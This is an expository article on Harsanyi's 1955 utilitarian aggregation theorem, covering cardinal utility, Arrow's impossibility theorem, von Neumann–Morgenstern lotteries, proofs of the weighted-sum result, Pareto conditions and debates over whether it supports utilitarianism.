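# Harsanyi's 1955 utilitarian theorem and the difference cardinal utilities make to social choice

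## What problem was Harsanyi trying to solve in 1955?

Harsanyi's theorem, a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy, connects what is better for a society with what its members prefer. John Harsanyi, an economist then at the University of Queensland, published it in 1955. He assumed that each member of a society ranks risky options by expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the social ranking has the same form, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the social value of an option is a weighted sum of its utilities to the individuals. Mongin (1994) counts this among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective ones.

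Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the good consists in the sum of everyone's well-being and that right action maximises this sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the later utilitarians John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for the doctrine but took the adding up for granted. By 1955, most economists had come to think that adding up people's well-being made no sense.

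### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person likes more. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, strawberries next and coconuts least. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. If the numbers show only her order of preference, they are ordinal utilities, and the size of the gap between 100 and 2 means nothing.

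With cardinal utilities, the sizes of the differences are meaningful too. If a banana has utility 1, a strawberry 0.7 and a coconut 0, then the difference between coconut and strawberry is more than twice the difference between strawberry and banana. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes the whole scale, as it does for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but on both scales the rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 30°C to 40°C.

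Even if Ann's and Bob's utilities are each measured on a cardinal scale, we cannot meaningfully add them without also assuming interpersonal comparability, which means that Ann's utility levels or differences can be meaningfully compared with Bob's. For example, a utilitarian who takes a strawberry from Bob and gives it to Ann has to know whether her gain exceeds his loss.

### Why economists stopped adding utilities

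Early in the twentieth century, English economists routinely compared different people's utilities, most often to defend redistribution. They reasoned that the more income people have, the less they value another pound. A rich person therefore values a pound less than a poor person does, so moving a pound from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not fall.

Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that the law of diminishing marginal utility applies only to one person's valuations, and that his colleagues had wrongly extended it to comparisons between people. He argued that if we disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, we can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. We cannot settle in the same way whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Each may claim the greater satisfaction, neither can inspect the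 other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as their supposed inferiors, an economist could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Robbins thought it convenient, and even necessary for a stable modern society, to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction. He denied only that science had established this.

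This is an argument against comparing different people's utilities. Whether one person's preferences can support a cardinal scale is a separate question, but economists gave up cardinal utility and interpersonal comparisons at about the same time. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) describes how they rebuilt their subject on preferences alone in the 1930s and 1940s and dropped the idea that utility is a quantity. Much of economics lost nothing by this. Ng points out in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can derive demand curves without comparing people's utilities. But questions of distribution do require such comparisons, so Ng defends them, though many of his fellow economists disagree.

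Economists were left with the criterion of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto for judging policies, under which a situation is optimal if nobody can gain without somebody losing. It settles few real choices. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of a tax on one commodity. On the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably would leave everyone better off, but many different redistributions would do that, and society needs some further criterion to pick one.

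Abram Bergson had proposed in 1938 that each person judge social welfare by his or her own values. His "social welfare function" could be any mathematical function of economic and other social variables that suited a person's ethical or political judgements. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) wrote that economists agreed on only one restriction, that social welfare should rise when one person gains and nobody loses. Suppose that Ann and Bob have utilities of 5 and 5 under one policy, and of 9 and 2 under another, and that an observer is willing to put them on a common scale. If she adds the utilities, the second policy ranks higher, by 11 to 10. If she multiplies them, the first ranks higher, by 25 to 18. Both methods satisfy the agreed restriction. Harsanyi wanted to know whether anything could justify adding utilities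 rather than combining them in some other way, without returning to the naive picture of utility that Robbins and the followers of Pareto had discredited.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow had meanwhile asked a more general question about procedures that turn individual rankings into a social ranking. The obvious procedure is a majority vote on each pair of options. His 1950 paper mentions disarmament, cold war and hot war as three options a community might face, and these can illustrate the problem with majority voting.

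| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disarmament | cold war | hot war |
| 2 | cold war | hot war | disarmament |
| 3 | hot war | disarmament | cold war |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war. Voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war. But voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the community picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

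Earlier writers had proposed particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow started from properties that any acceptable method should have and asked which methods have them. He needed the notion of a profile, one complete list of everyone's preferences. In the form now usual, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five conditions:

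- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible profile. Three people ranking three options can produce 2,197 of them, counting ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties and never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society follows on every pair of options in every profile.
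- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure satisfies all five. (His 1950 version had no Pareto condition. He required that an option never lose ground by rising in people's rankings, and that no social preference be immune to what people want, and he derived respect for unanimity from these two together with independence.)

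Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, and letting one person decide meets every condition except non-dictatorship. A points system shows what the independence condition excludes. In Arrow's example, three voters each rank four candidates and give them four, three, two and one points in order of preference. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x beats z by 10 points to 8. If the first two voters change their rankings to x, z, y, w, then z ties with x at 10 points, even though nobody has changed his mind about x and z. Arrow's own illustration was to remove y from the list, which also produces a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a long dispute over whether that illustration fits, since his condition concerns changes in people's preferences while the options stay the same.

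The points system can be defended as a crude measure of strength of preference, since a voter who puts y between x and z perhaps prefers x to z more strongly than a voter who ranks them next to each other. But Arrow's procedures receive only rankings, and he assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that even if someone could measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, there would be no way to say how strong Ann's preference must be to outweigh Bob's opposite one. This is Robbins's objection again. Anyone who wants strength of preference to count therefore needs both a measure for each person and a way to compare the measures.

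### A cardinal scale from lotteries

In their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* of 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to measure each person's utility from choices under risk. Their method uses lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose Ann prefers a banana to a strawberry and a strawberry to a coconut. She can have the strawberry for certain, or a lottery that gives her a banana with some probability and otherwise a coconut. She takes the lottery if the banana is nearly certain and the strawberry if the banana is very unlikely. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, the strawberry gets a utility of 0.7, on a scale where a coconut has 0 and a banana 1. If it were 10%, the strawberry would get 0.1, much nearer the coconut.

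The procedure works only if her preferences hang together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four axioms that are enough, given some further assumptions about lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, Ann finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
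- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Continuity ensures that the strawberry has a number. It rules out an Ann who dreads coconuts so much that she would refuse any risk of one, however small, when she could have a strawberry for certain. Independence does the work when lotteries become more complicated. Suppose that an apple has utility 0.4 for Ann, and offer her a lottery with equal chances of a strawberry and an apple. She is indifferent between the strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana, so she will accept that chance in its place. She will likewise accept a 40% chance of a banana in place of the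 apple. What she now holds is a lottery between a banana and a coconut in which the probability of the banana is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The utility of the original lottery is therefore 0.55, halfway between the utilities of the strawberry and the apple. The same substitution works for any lottery, so a lottery's utility always equals its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Harsanyi used a slightly different list of axioms, from the economist Jacob Marschak, in which a substitution principle replaces independence. Harsanyi regarded that principle as the decisive one for getting a cardinal scale rather than just an ordinal one.

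We set the coconut at 0 and the banana at 1 for convenience. If we instead give the coconut 10 and the banana 60, the strawberry moves to 45, the apple to 30 and the lottery between them to 37.5, which is still halfway. The new numbers imply the same choices for Ann. In general, we can replace a utility function u with au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. This is called a positive affine transformation. It changes the unit and the zero of the scale but keeps the ratios between differences the same. Utilities can also fall outside the two endpoints. If Ann likes grapes even better than bananas, and is indifferent between a banana and an 80% chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise, then grapes have utility 1/0.8, or 1.25, on the original scale.

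Von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM) utility rests on evidence of a kind that Robbins accepted, since one can ask Ann about lotteries or watch her choose, but it does not answer his objection to comparing different people's utilities. Suppose Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, but his utility for a strawberry is 0.4 and Ann's is 0.7. This does not show that Ann would get more out of the strawberry, because multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten would describe his preferences equally well. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that even two people with identical preferences among lotteries may differ in their levels of utility, because the preferences fix neither the zero nor the unit. A number that comes from gambles may also partly reflect Ann's taste for risk, and not only her welfare, that is, how well her life goes.

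### What Harsanyi added

Harsanyi's step was to apply the theory of lotteries to social judgements as well as to individual ones. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe him as running against the tide, since the welfare economics of the time, Arrow's work included, dealt most naturally with options whose outcomes everyone knows for certain. In a short paper of 1953 he proposed that a judgement about social welfare is the choice a person would make with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The paper of 1955 contains the theorem at issue here, in which the social utility W takes the form

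W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the VNM utilities of the n individuals, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant.

Harsanyi used preferences "from a social standpoint" to mean one person's value judgements about social welfare, not the preferences of a collective mind. As in Bergson's account, these judgements may differ from person to person, but the theorem restricts them more than Bergson did. An observer who accepts its assumptions can still choose the weights on each person's utility, but she can no longer judge social welfare by multiplying Ann's utility by Bob's.

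Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Marcus Fleming with deriving an additive result from axioms before Harsanyi, in 1952, without using probabilities. Harsanyi discussed and endorsed Fleming's result in his 1955 paper. The main idea behind it is separability. Suppose that a choice between two policies matters to Ann and Bob, while Carol is equally well off under either. Then the better policy should be the same whether Carol is rich or destitute. Someone who cares how Ann and Bob fare relative to Carol will reject this assumption, and with it Fleming's argument. Harsanyi's argument uses lotteries and relies on different assumptions, chiefly that social preferences obey the expected-utility axioms.

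The first question is exactly what the theorem proves given those concessions, and whether a weighted sum of VNM utilities is the sum of well-being that utilitarians had in mind. The second is whether cardinal utilities, which Arrow had excluded by assumption, would remove his impossibility result. Amartya Sen later showed that VNM utilities do not, so long as nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's.

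## What does the aggregation theorem say, and why is it true?

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of n people and a fixed set of lotteries. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, so each person i has a VNM utility function uᵢ.
- Social preferences among the same lotteries also satisfy the VNM axioms, so they have a utility function W of the same kind.
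- Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the two are equally good socially.

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery x,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

None of the premises requires adding utilities or comparing one person's with another's. Pareto indifference applies only when everyone is indifferent between two lotteries. The conclusion holds whatever zero and unit we choose for each person's scale. If we double all of Bob's utilities, we halve his weight, and if we add 10 to them, we adjust the constant b to compensate. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between lotteries because it adds the same amount to each.

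### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people who receive fruit. They replace Pareto indifference with a stronger premise, the ex ante Pareto principle. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, then it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, then it is better socially. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

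In the earlier example, a strawberry has utility 0.7 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob, on scales from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Each cares only about their own fruit. We want to find x, the social utility of giving each of them a strawberry.

The ex ante Pareto principle implies that the best allocation is a banana each and the worst is a coconut each, so we set the social scale by giving these allocations social utilities of 1 and 0. We then compare two lotteries that depend on a coin toss.

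| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | strawberry for Ann, strawberry for Bob | coconut for Ann, coconut for Bob |
| Apart | strawberry for Ann, coconut for Bob | coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

In both lotteries Ann has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so she is indifferent between the two lotteries, and so is Bob. Together and Apart are therefore equally good socially. The social utility of Together is 0.5x + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5x.

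To value Apart, we need the social utility of a strawberry for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so giving Ann the gamble is just as good socially as giving her the strawberry. Let w be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. If Ann loses the gamble, both have coconuts, which has a social utility of 0. The gamble therefore has a social utility of 0.7w, and so does a strawberry for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Similarly, if v is the social utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a social utility of 0.4v.

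Since Together and Apart are equally good,

0.5x = 0.5 × 0.7w + 0.5 × 0.4v, and so x = 0.7w + 0.4v.

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The same argument works for any other fruit. If Ann and Bob each get a banana, it gives 1 = w + v. If w is 0.6, then v is 0.4, and the social utility of each getting a strawberry is 0.58. The formula extends to lotteries over allocations, because the social utility of a lottery is the expected social utility of its outcomes.

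The value of w depends on the social preferences, and in particular on how large a chance of bananas for both would be exactly as good as a banana for Ann alone. The argument does not determine this value.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that social utilities add up because probabilities do. The probability that a lottery leads to a given result is the sum of the probabilities of the different ways it can do so, and the proof turns social utilities into such probabilities. The ex ante Pareto principle links Together and Apart. Anyone who cares about equality of outcomes has a reason to resist this link, since Apart always leaves one person with a strawberry and the other with a coconut, and Together never does.

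The calculation uses only the indifference part of the principle. The rest of the principle orders the allocations, so w and v lie between 0 and 1.

### What if outcomes cannot be recombined?

Suppose that Ann and Bob share one bowl and always eat the same fruit. Then Ann cannot get a strawberry while Bob gets a coconut, so Apart does not exist and the proof above fails. Many social choices are like this. In Arrow's example, one voter cannot have disarmament while another has the cold war.

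Harsanyi's own proof has the same gap. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with noticing, in 1983, that the proof tacitly assumes that any outcome for one person can go with any outcome for another. Harsanyi stated the assumption only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because ethical theory can discuss cases that are merely logically possible. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, by contrast, think that Harsanyi's wording was faulty but that one can reconstruct what he seemed to assume as simple facts about convex sets.

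The theorem does not need the assumption. Zoltan Domotor published a proof without it in 1979. Fishburn (1984), in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, gave another, which Coulhon and Mongin describe as a lengthy induction. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, used a separating hyperplane, a flat surface that divides two convex sets. Coulhon and Mongin's proof is much shorter than Fishburn's, and we can follow it using the shared bowl.

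### The general proof

We can describe each lottery by listing the utility it gives each person, starting with Ann. A shared banana gives (1, 1), a shared coconut (0, 0) and a shared strawberry (0.7, 0.4).

Pareto indifference implies that W depends only on the list of individual utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the lotteries must have the same social utility. We can therefore write W(x) = F(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) for some function F. So far F could be any function, such as a product or a minimum.

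Let K be the set of all lists that some lottery produces. If we run lottery x with probability λ and lottery y otherwise, person i's expected utility is λuᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)uᵢ(y). The list for this mixture therefore lies on the line segment between the lists for x and y, and we can reach every point on that segment by varying λ from 0 to 1. So K is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. For the shared bowl, K is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.4).

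W is an expected utility too, so the social utility of the mixture is λW(x) + (1 − λ)W(y). If p and q are the lists for x and y, this means that

F(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λF(p) + (1 − λ)F(q).

A function with this property is affine. This step rules out products and minimums because it requires F to change at a constant rate along every straight line in K.

It remains to show that an affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. With two people, we can picture F as a height above each point of K. The heights at the three corners of the triangle determine a flat plane. Every other point of the triangle is a mixture of the corners, so its height lies on the same plane. The equation of a plane is

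height = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b,

which is the formula we wanted. If K has some other shape, we can start with a triangle inside it. Any other point of K lies on a line that passes through the triangle, and because the height changes at a constant rate along this line, the point must be on the plane as well. If K is only a line or a single point, the result is even easier. For any number of people, Coulhon and Mongin do the algebraic equivalent. They move the origin to a point inside K, subtract the value of F there, and extend what is left to a linear function on the whole space.

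Suppose the social utilities in the shared-bowl case are 1 for a banana, 0 for a coconut and 0.55 for a strawberry. The coconut gives b = 0, the banana gives a₁ + a₂ = 1, and the strawberry gives 0.7a₁ + 0.4a₂ = 0.55. Both weights are therefore 0.5, even though Ann and Bob always eat the same fruit.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a different argument for cases with finitely many outcomes, adapted from a proof by the economist Peter Hammond. The argument represents each person's utility function as a vector, with one number for each outcome, and includes the vector (1, 1, …, 1) alongside these to stand for the constant. It splits W into a combination of these vectors and a remainder r at right angles to all of them. It then takes the lottery in which every outcome is equally likely and changes its probabilities by tr, where t is a small number.

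Since r is at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1), its entries add up to zero, so the new probabilities still add up to one. Since r is also at right angles to every person's vector, nobody's expected utility changes. Everyone is therefore indifferent to the change, and by Pareto indifference the expected value of W cannot change either. But it changes by t times the squared length of r, so r must be zero. W is therefore a combination of the individual utilities and the constant, with no remainder representing a social concern that no individual shares.

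### Which Pareto condition fixes the signs?

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Hänni points out that minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies this condition. A planner who wanted everyone to do as badly as possible would still be indifferent whenever everyone else was.

Negative weights can also be less obvious. Suppose the social utility of the shared strawberry is 0.85 instead of 0.55. The same equations now give Ann a weight of 1.5 and Bob a weight of −0.5. To see the problem, compare the strawberry with a lottery that gives them a banana with a probability of 70% and otherwise a coconut. Ann is indifferent, and Bob prefers the lottery, which has utility 0.7 for him against 0.4 for the strawberry. Yet the strawberry ranks higher socially, by 0.85 to 0.7.

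Stronger Pareto conditions exclude such cases.

| Condition | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between x and y, they are equally good socially. | may have any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then x is at least as good socially. | can be chosen so that none is negative |
| Strong Pareto (the ex ante Pareto principle) | As for semistrong Pareto, and x is better socially if someone also prefers it. | can be chosen so that all are positive |

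Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves results with the same pattern for rules that cover every profile of VNM utilities. In the shared-bowl case, semistrong Pareto confines the social utility of a strawberry to the range from Bob's utility of 0.4 to Ann's of 0.7. At 0.7, the social ranking is Ann's, and Bob has zero weight. Strong Pareto excludes both ends of the range, so Ann and Bob both have positive weight.

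Economists sometimes state the theorem in terms of strict preference instead. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey 2024) describes Harsanyi's principle as the requirement that society prefer A to B if every individual strictly prefers A to B. This also leads to nonnegative weights, provided that there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone strictly ranks in the same order. Suppose that everyone strictly prefers a banana to a coconut and finds x at least as good as y. If we mix a small chance of a banana into x and the same chance of a coconut into y, everyone strictly prefers the mixture with x, so society does too. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the social utilities of the mixtures approach those of x and y, so x is socially at least as good as y. But if Ann and Bob have exactly opposite preferences, they never strictly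 rank two lotteries in the same order, so any social ranking satisfies the condition.

### When are the weights unique?

Suppose Carol shares the bowl with Ann and Bob. Like them, she gives a banana utility 1 and a coconut 0, and she gives a strawberry 0.5. For every fruit, her utility then equals one third of Ann's plus two thirds of Bob's. We can therefore write the social utility function with weights of 0.5 for Ann, 0.5 for Bob and 0 for Carol, or with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Both sets of weights give a strawberry a social utility of 0.55, and they rank all lotteries the same way. The social ranking is definite, but we cannot determine Carol's weight from it.

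Coulhon and Mongin credit Fishburn with the exact condition for unique weights. For each person, there must be two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. They add that this is the same as requiring that nobody's utility function be a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Their proof uses Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Carol is indifferent whenever all the others are. Then her preferences relate to theirs as Pareto indifference relates social preferences to individual ones, so by the theorem her utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. We can then move weight from her to them, or from them to her, without changing W.

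When people receive separate fruit, the condition is easy to meet, since we can change Ann's fruit and leave everyone else's alone. It is much harder to meet when everyone shares the same outcomes. With three possible outcomes, at most two people's utilities can be independent in the required sense, and with m outcomes, at most m − 1 people's can. If millions of voters rank lotteries over five policies, no social ranking of those lotteries can determine a unique weight for each voter.

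One remedy is to leave out people whose utilities depend on the others' until no such people remain. Those who are left then have unique weights. However, in the example we could leave out any one of Carol, Ann or Bob, and Coulhon and Mongin admit that the choice is arbitrary.

They also claimed that strong Pareto does not guarantee positive weights in such cases. This seems to be a mistake, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. A theorem in Nascimento's *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2026) implies that a list of positive weights then always exists, although other lists may also describe the same W. Suppose that Bob's utility is always minus Ann's, and that W equals Ann's utility. We can write W with weights of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, or 0 for Ann and −1 for Bob, but also with positive weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

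Even when the weights are unique, they are fixed only for a single profile. If Ann changes her mind about strawberries, the premises allow the weights to change too. Coulhon and Mongin therefore studied rules that assign a social VNM utility function to every profile of individual ones. They required that an option's social utility depend only on the list of utilities people get from it, whichever profile the list comes from. Any such rule must use the same weights in every profile. If swapping any two people's utility functions also doesn't change the result, the weights must be equal.

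### Why do non-linear rules fail?

Harsanyi's premises rule out other ways of ranking outcomes, such as by how well the worst-off person does. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of (1, 0), option B gives them (0, 1) and option C gives them (0.4, 0.4). If the social utility of each outcome is the lowest utility in it, then A and B have social utilities of 0 and C has 0.4. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to C. But its expected social utility is 0, so society prefers C, which violates the Pareto premise.

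A coin toss between A and B has an expected social utility of 0, because A and B each have a social utility of 0, so society ranks C above the toss. But each person has an expected utility of 0.5 from the toss and only 0.4 from C, so both prefer the toss. The same conflict arises if social utility is the product of the two people's utilities, since A and B then get 0 and C gets 0.16.

With only these three options, the lowest-utility rule does not violate Pareto indifference, so Harsanyi's formula must still apply. It does, with the weights

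W = 2 − 2u₁ − 2u₂.

This formula gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, exactly as the rule does. The weights are negative, which is why the rule can contradict a unanimous preference. If we add an option D that gives (0.5, 0.5), the formula fails. Both people are indifferent between D and the coin toss, but the lowest-utility rule gives D a social utility of 0.5 and the toss 0. That violates Pareto indifference, so no weights can reproduce the rule.

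We could try to rescue the rule by applying it to expected utilities instead of outcomes. The coin toss then scores 0.5, the lowest expected utility anyone has, and beats C, as the Pareto condition requires. But A and B each score 0, so the rule treats a toss between two equally good options as better than either of them. This violates the independence axiom for social preferences, under which such a toss is exactly as good as A for certain.

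### Small violations of the Pareto condition

Real social preferences may respect unanimity only roughly, and the theorem would be of little practical use if slight departures from its premises invalidated its conclusion. Nascimento examines what happens to the weighted sum when the Pareto condition is weakened. Individual and social preferences still satisfy the VNM axioms, but if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social utilities of those lotteries may differ by up to a fixed amount ε.

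Nascimento proves that this weaker condition holds if and only if there is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, that is within ε/2 of W for every lottery. In symbols,

|W(x) − (a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b)| ≤ ε/2 for every x.

One direction is easy. If two lotteries give everyone the same utilities, the weighted sum is the same for both, so if W is always within ε/2 of that sum, its values for the two lotteries differ by at most ε. The converse is harder, and Nascimento's proof uses the minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved for two-player games. The factor of one half comes from the choice of the constant b. Nascimento first finds weights for which the gap between W and the weighted sum stays within a range of width at most ε. Setting b to the middle of that range leaves an error of at most ε/2.

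The same bound applies, with non-negative weights, if semistrong Pareto is relaxed so that an option everyone finds at least as good may have a social utility up to ε lower. Nascimento also shows that when there are finitely many outcomes, the distance between W and the nearest weighted sum with non-negative weights is exactly half the largest violation of semistrong Pareto.

Nascimento adapts an example from the economist John Weymark with three outcomes, red, green and blue. Ann's utility is 1 for red and 0 for green and blue, while Bob's is 0 for red and 1 for green and blue. Both are indifferent between green and blue, so if the social utilities are 0 for red, 0.9 for green and 1 for blue, Pareto indifference fails by 0.1. A weighted sum with a weight of 0 on Ann's utility and 0.95 on Bob's gives 0, 0.95 and 0.95, which is within 0.05 of the social utility for every outcome.

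If green instead has a social utility of 0, the violation grows to 1, the whole range of W. The theorem still guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but so does a constant of 0.5, which doesn't depend on either person's utility. The result is therefore informative only if ε is smaller than the range of W.

The size of ε also depends on the unit of social utility. If we multiply W by ten, every violation becomes ten times as large, so we have to fix a scale, for instance from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, before we can call a violation small. Rescaling individual utilities doesn't change the size of violations, since we can adjust the weights to compensate.

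In an approximate version of the theorem, a positive weight also does not show that someone's preferences have any influence. In another of Nascimento's examples, the social ranking is simply one person's ranking. It ignores the other person even when the first is indifferent, so it violates strong Pareto. But it satisfies the relaxed version for every positive ε, because we can give the other person a tiny positive weight and stay within the tolerance.

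We can use Nascimento's formula to measure how far the lowest-utility rule is from a weighted sum. Suppose each of two people can have a utility of 0 or 1, and all four combinations are possible. A lottery with even chances of (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a lottery with even chances of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The lowest-utility rule gives the first lottery a social utility of 0.5 and the second a social utility of 0. No violation is larger than this difference of 0.5, so the best weighted sum has a maximum error of half of that, or 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding half of each person's utility and subtracting 0.25 from the total achieves this error.

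## Does the theorem establish utilitarianism?

Harsanyi offered his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. A utilitarian ranks outcomes by total welfare,

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where wᵢ is person i's welfare, and everyone counts equally. Harsanyi's formula adds VNM utilities instead, and the theorem leaves the weights on them open. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, separates two problems here. Even if VNM utility measures welfare perfectly, a society can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and still count Ann's welfare twice as heavily as Bob's. And even if the weights are equal, the quantity that society adds up may not be welfare.

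### Equal weights

In the fruit example, social utility was 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's. If we rescale Ann's utilities to run from 0 to 0.6 and Bob's from 0 to 0.4, social utility is the sum of the two. But this works for any positive weights, including those of a society that cares a thousand times more about Ann than about Bob. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with Ann getting more welfare from a banana than Bob does and society counting their gains equally, but also with both getting the same amount and society favouring Ann.

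Gustafsson and Kowalczyk exclude favouritism with a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Let A(w) and B(w) be what Ann and Bob contribute to social utility when they are at welfare level w, with any weights already included. By impartiality, it makes no difference whether Ann is at level 5 and Bob at level 2 or the other way round, so

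A(5) + B(2) = A(2) + B(5), and hence A(5) − A(2) = B(5) − B(2).

Raising Ann from level 2 to level 5 adds as much social utility as raising Bob from level 2 to level 5. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so A and B can differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes. Society therefore uses a single function for everyone. A society that counted Ann double, with A(w) = 2w and B(w) = w, would violate the principle, because it would assign 12 to the outcome with Ann at 5 and Bob at 2, but 9 to the outcome with their levels swapped.

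The argument needs Ann's level of welfare to be comparable with Bob's, but it does not need a full scale of welfare, since 5 and 2 could be just labels for a higher and a lower level. It also works within a single profile. Karni and Weymark (2024) also derive equal weights from a single profile, using different axioms, and point out that this contradicts an earlier claim of Mongin's.

### Does the theorem involve comparisons between people?

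Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's premises require comparisons of welfare between people. John Broome, who did much to popularise Harsanyi's work, wrote in 1987 that the theorem simply assumes such comparisons are possible. The completeness axiom gives this view some support. It requires society to rank giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut against giving Ann the coconut and Bob the banana, and it is hard to see how society could do so sensibly without weighing Ann's gain against Bob's loss.

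Richard Jeffrey argued in 1971 that comparisons of different people's utilities are a result of the theorem. We start with everyone's preferences and a social ranking that we judge to be fair. If society is indifferent between replacing Ann's coconut with a strawberry and replacing Bob's with a banana, we can infer that the two improvements are equally large. Karni and Weymark describe a related view, on which we can infer from a social observer's choices how she compares people's utilities. However, an observer who thinks Ann gains more from a banana may make the same choices as one who thinks Ann and Bob gain equally but cares more about Ann. Jeffrey's condition that the ranking be fair rules out the biased observer, but we seem to need some idea of how much each person gains before we can judge that a ranking is fair.

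Jacob Nebel rejects both views in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He argues that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor yields them, and that we can make sense of this if we treat Harsanyi's weights as constants with units of their own. A shopping bill works in the same way. If flour costs £1 a kilo and milk £2 a litre, then two kilos of flour and three litres of milk cost

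£1 per kilo × 2 kilos + £2 per litre × 3 litres = £8.

We can add the two costs without asking whether a kilo is more than a litre, because the prices convert both quantities into money. Similarly, the weights convert Ann's utility and Bob's utility into social value. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel and say that adding different individuals' goods directly would be as nonsensical as adding lengths and masses.

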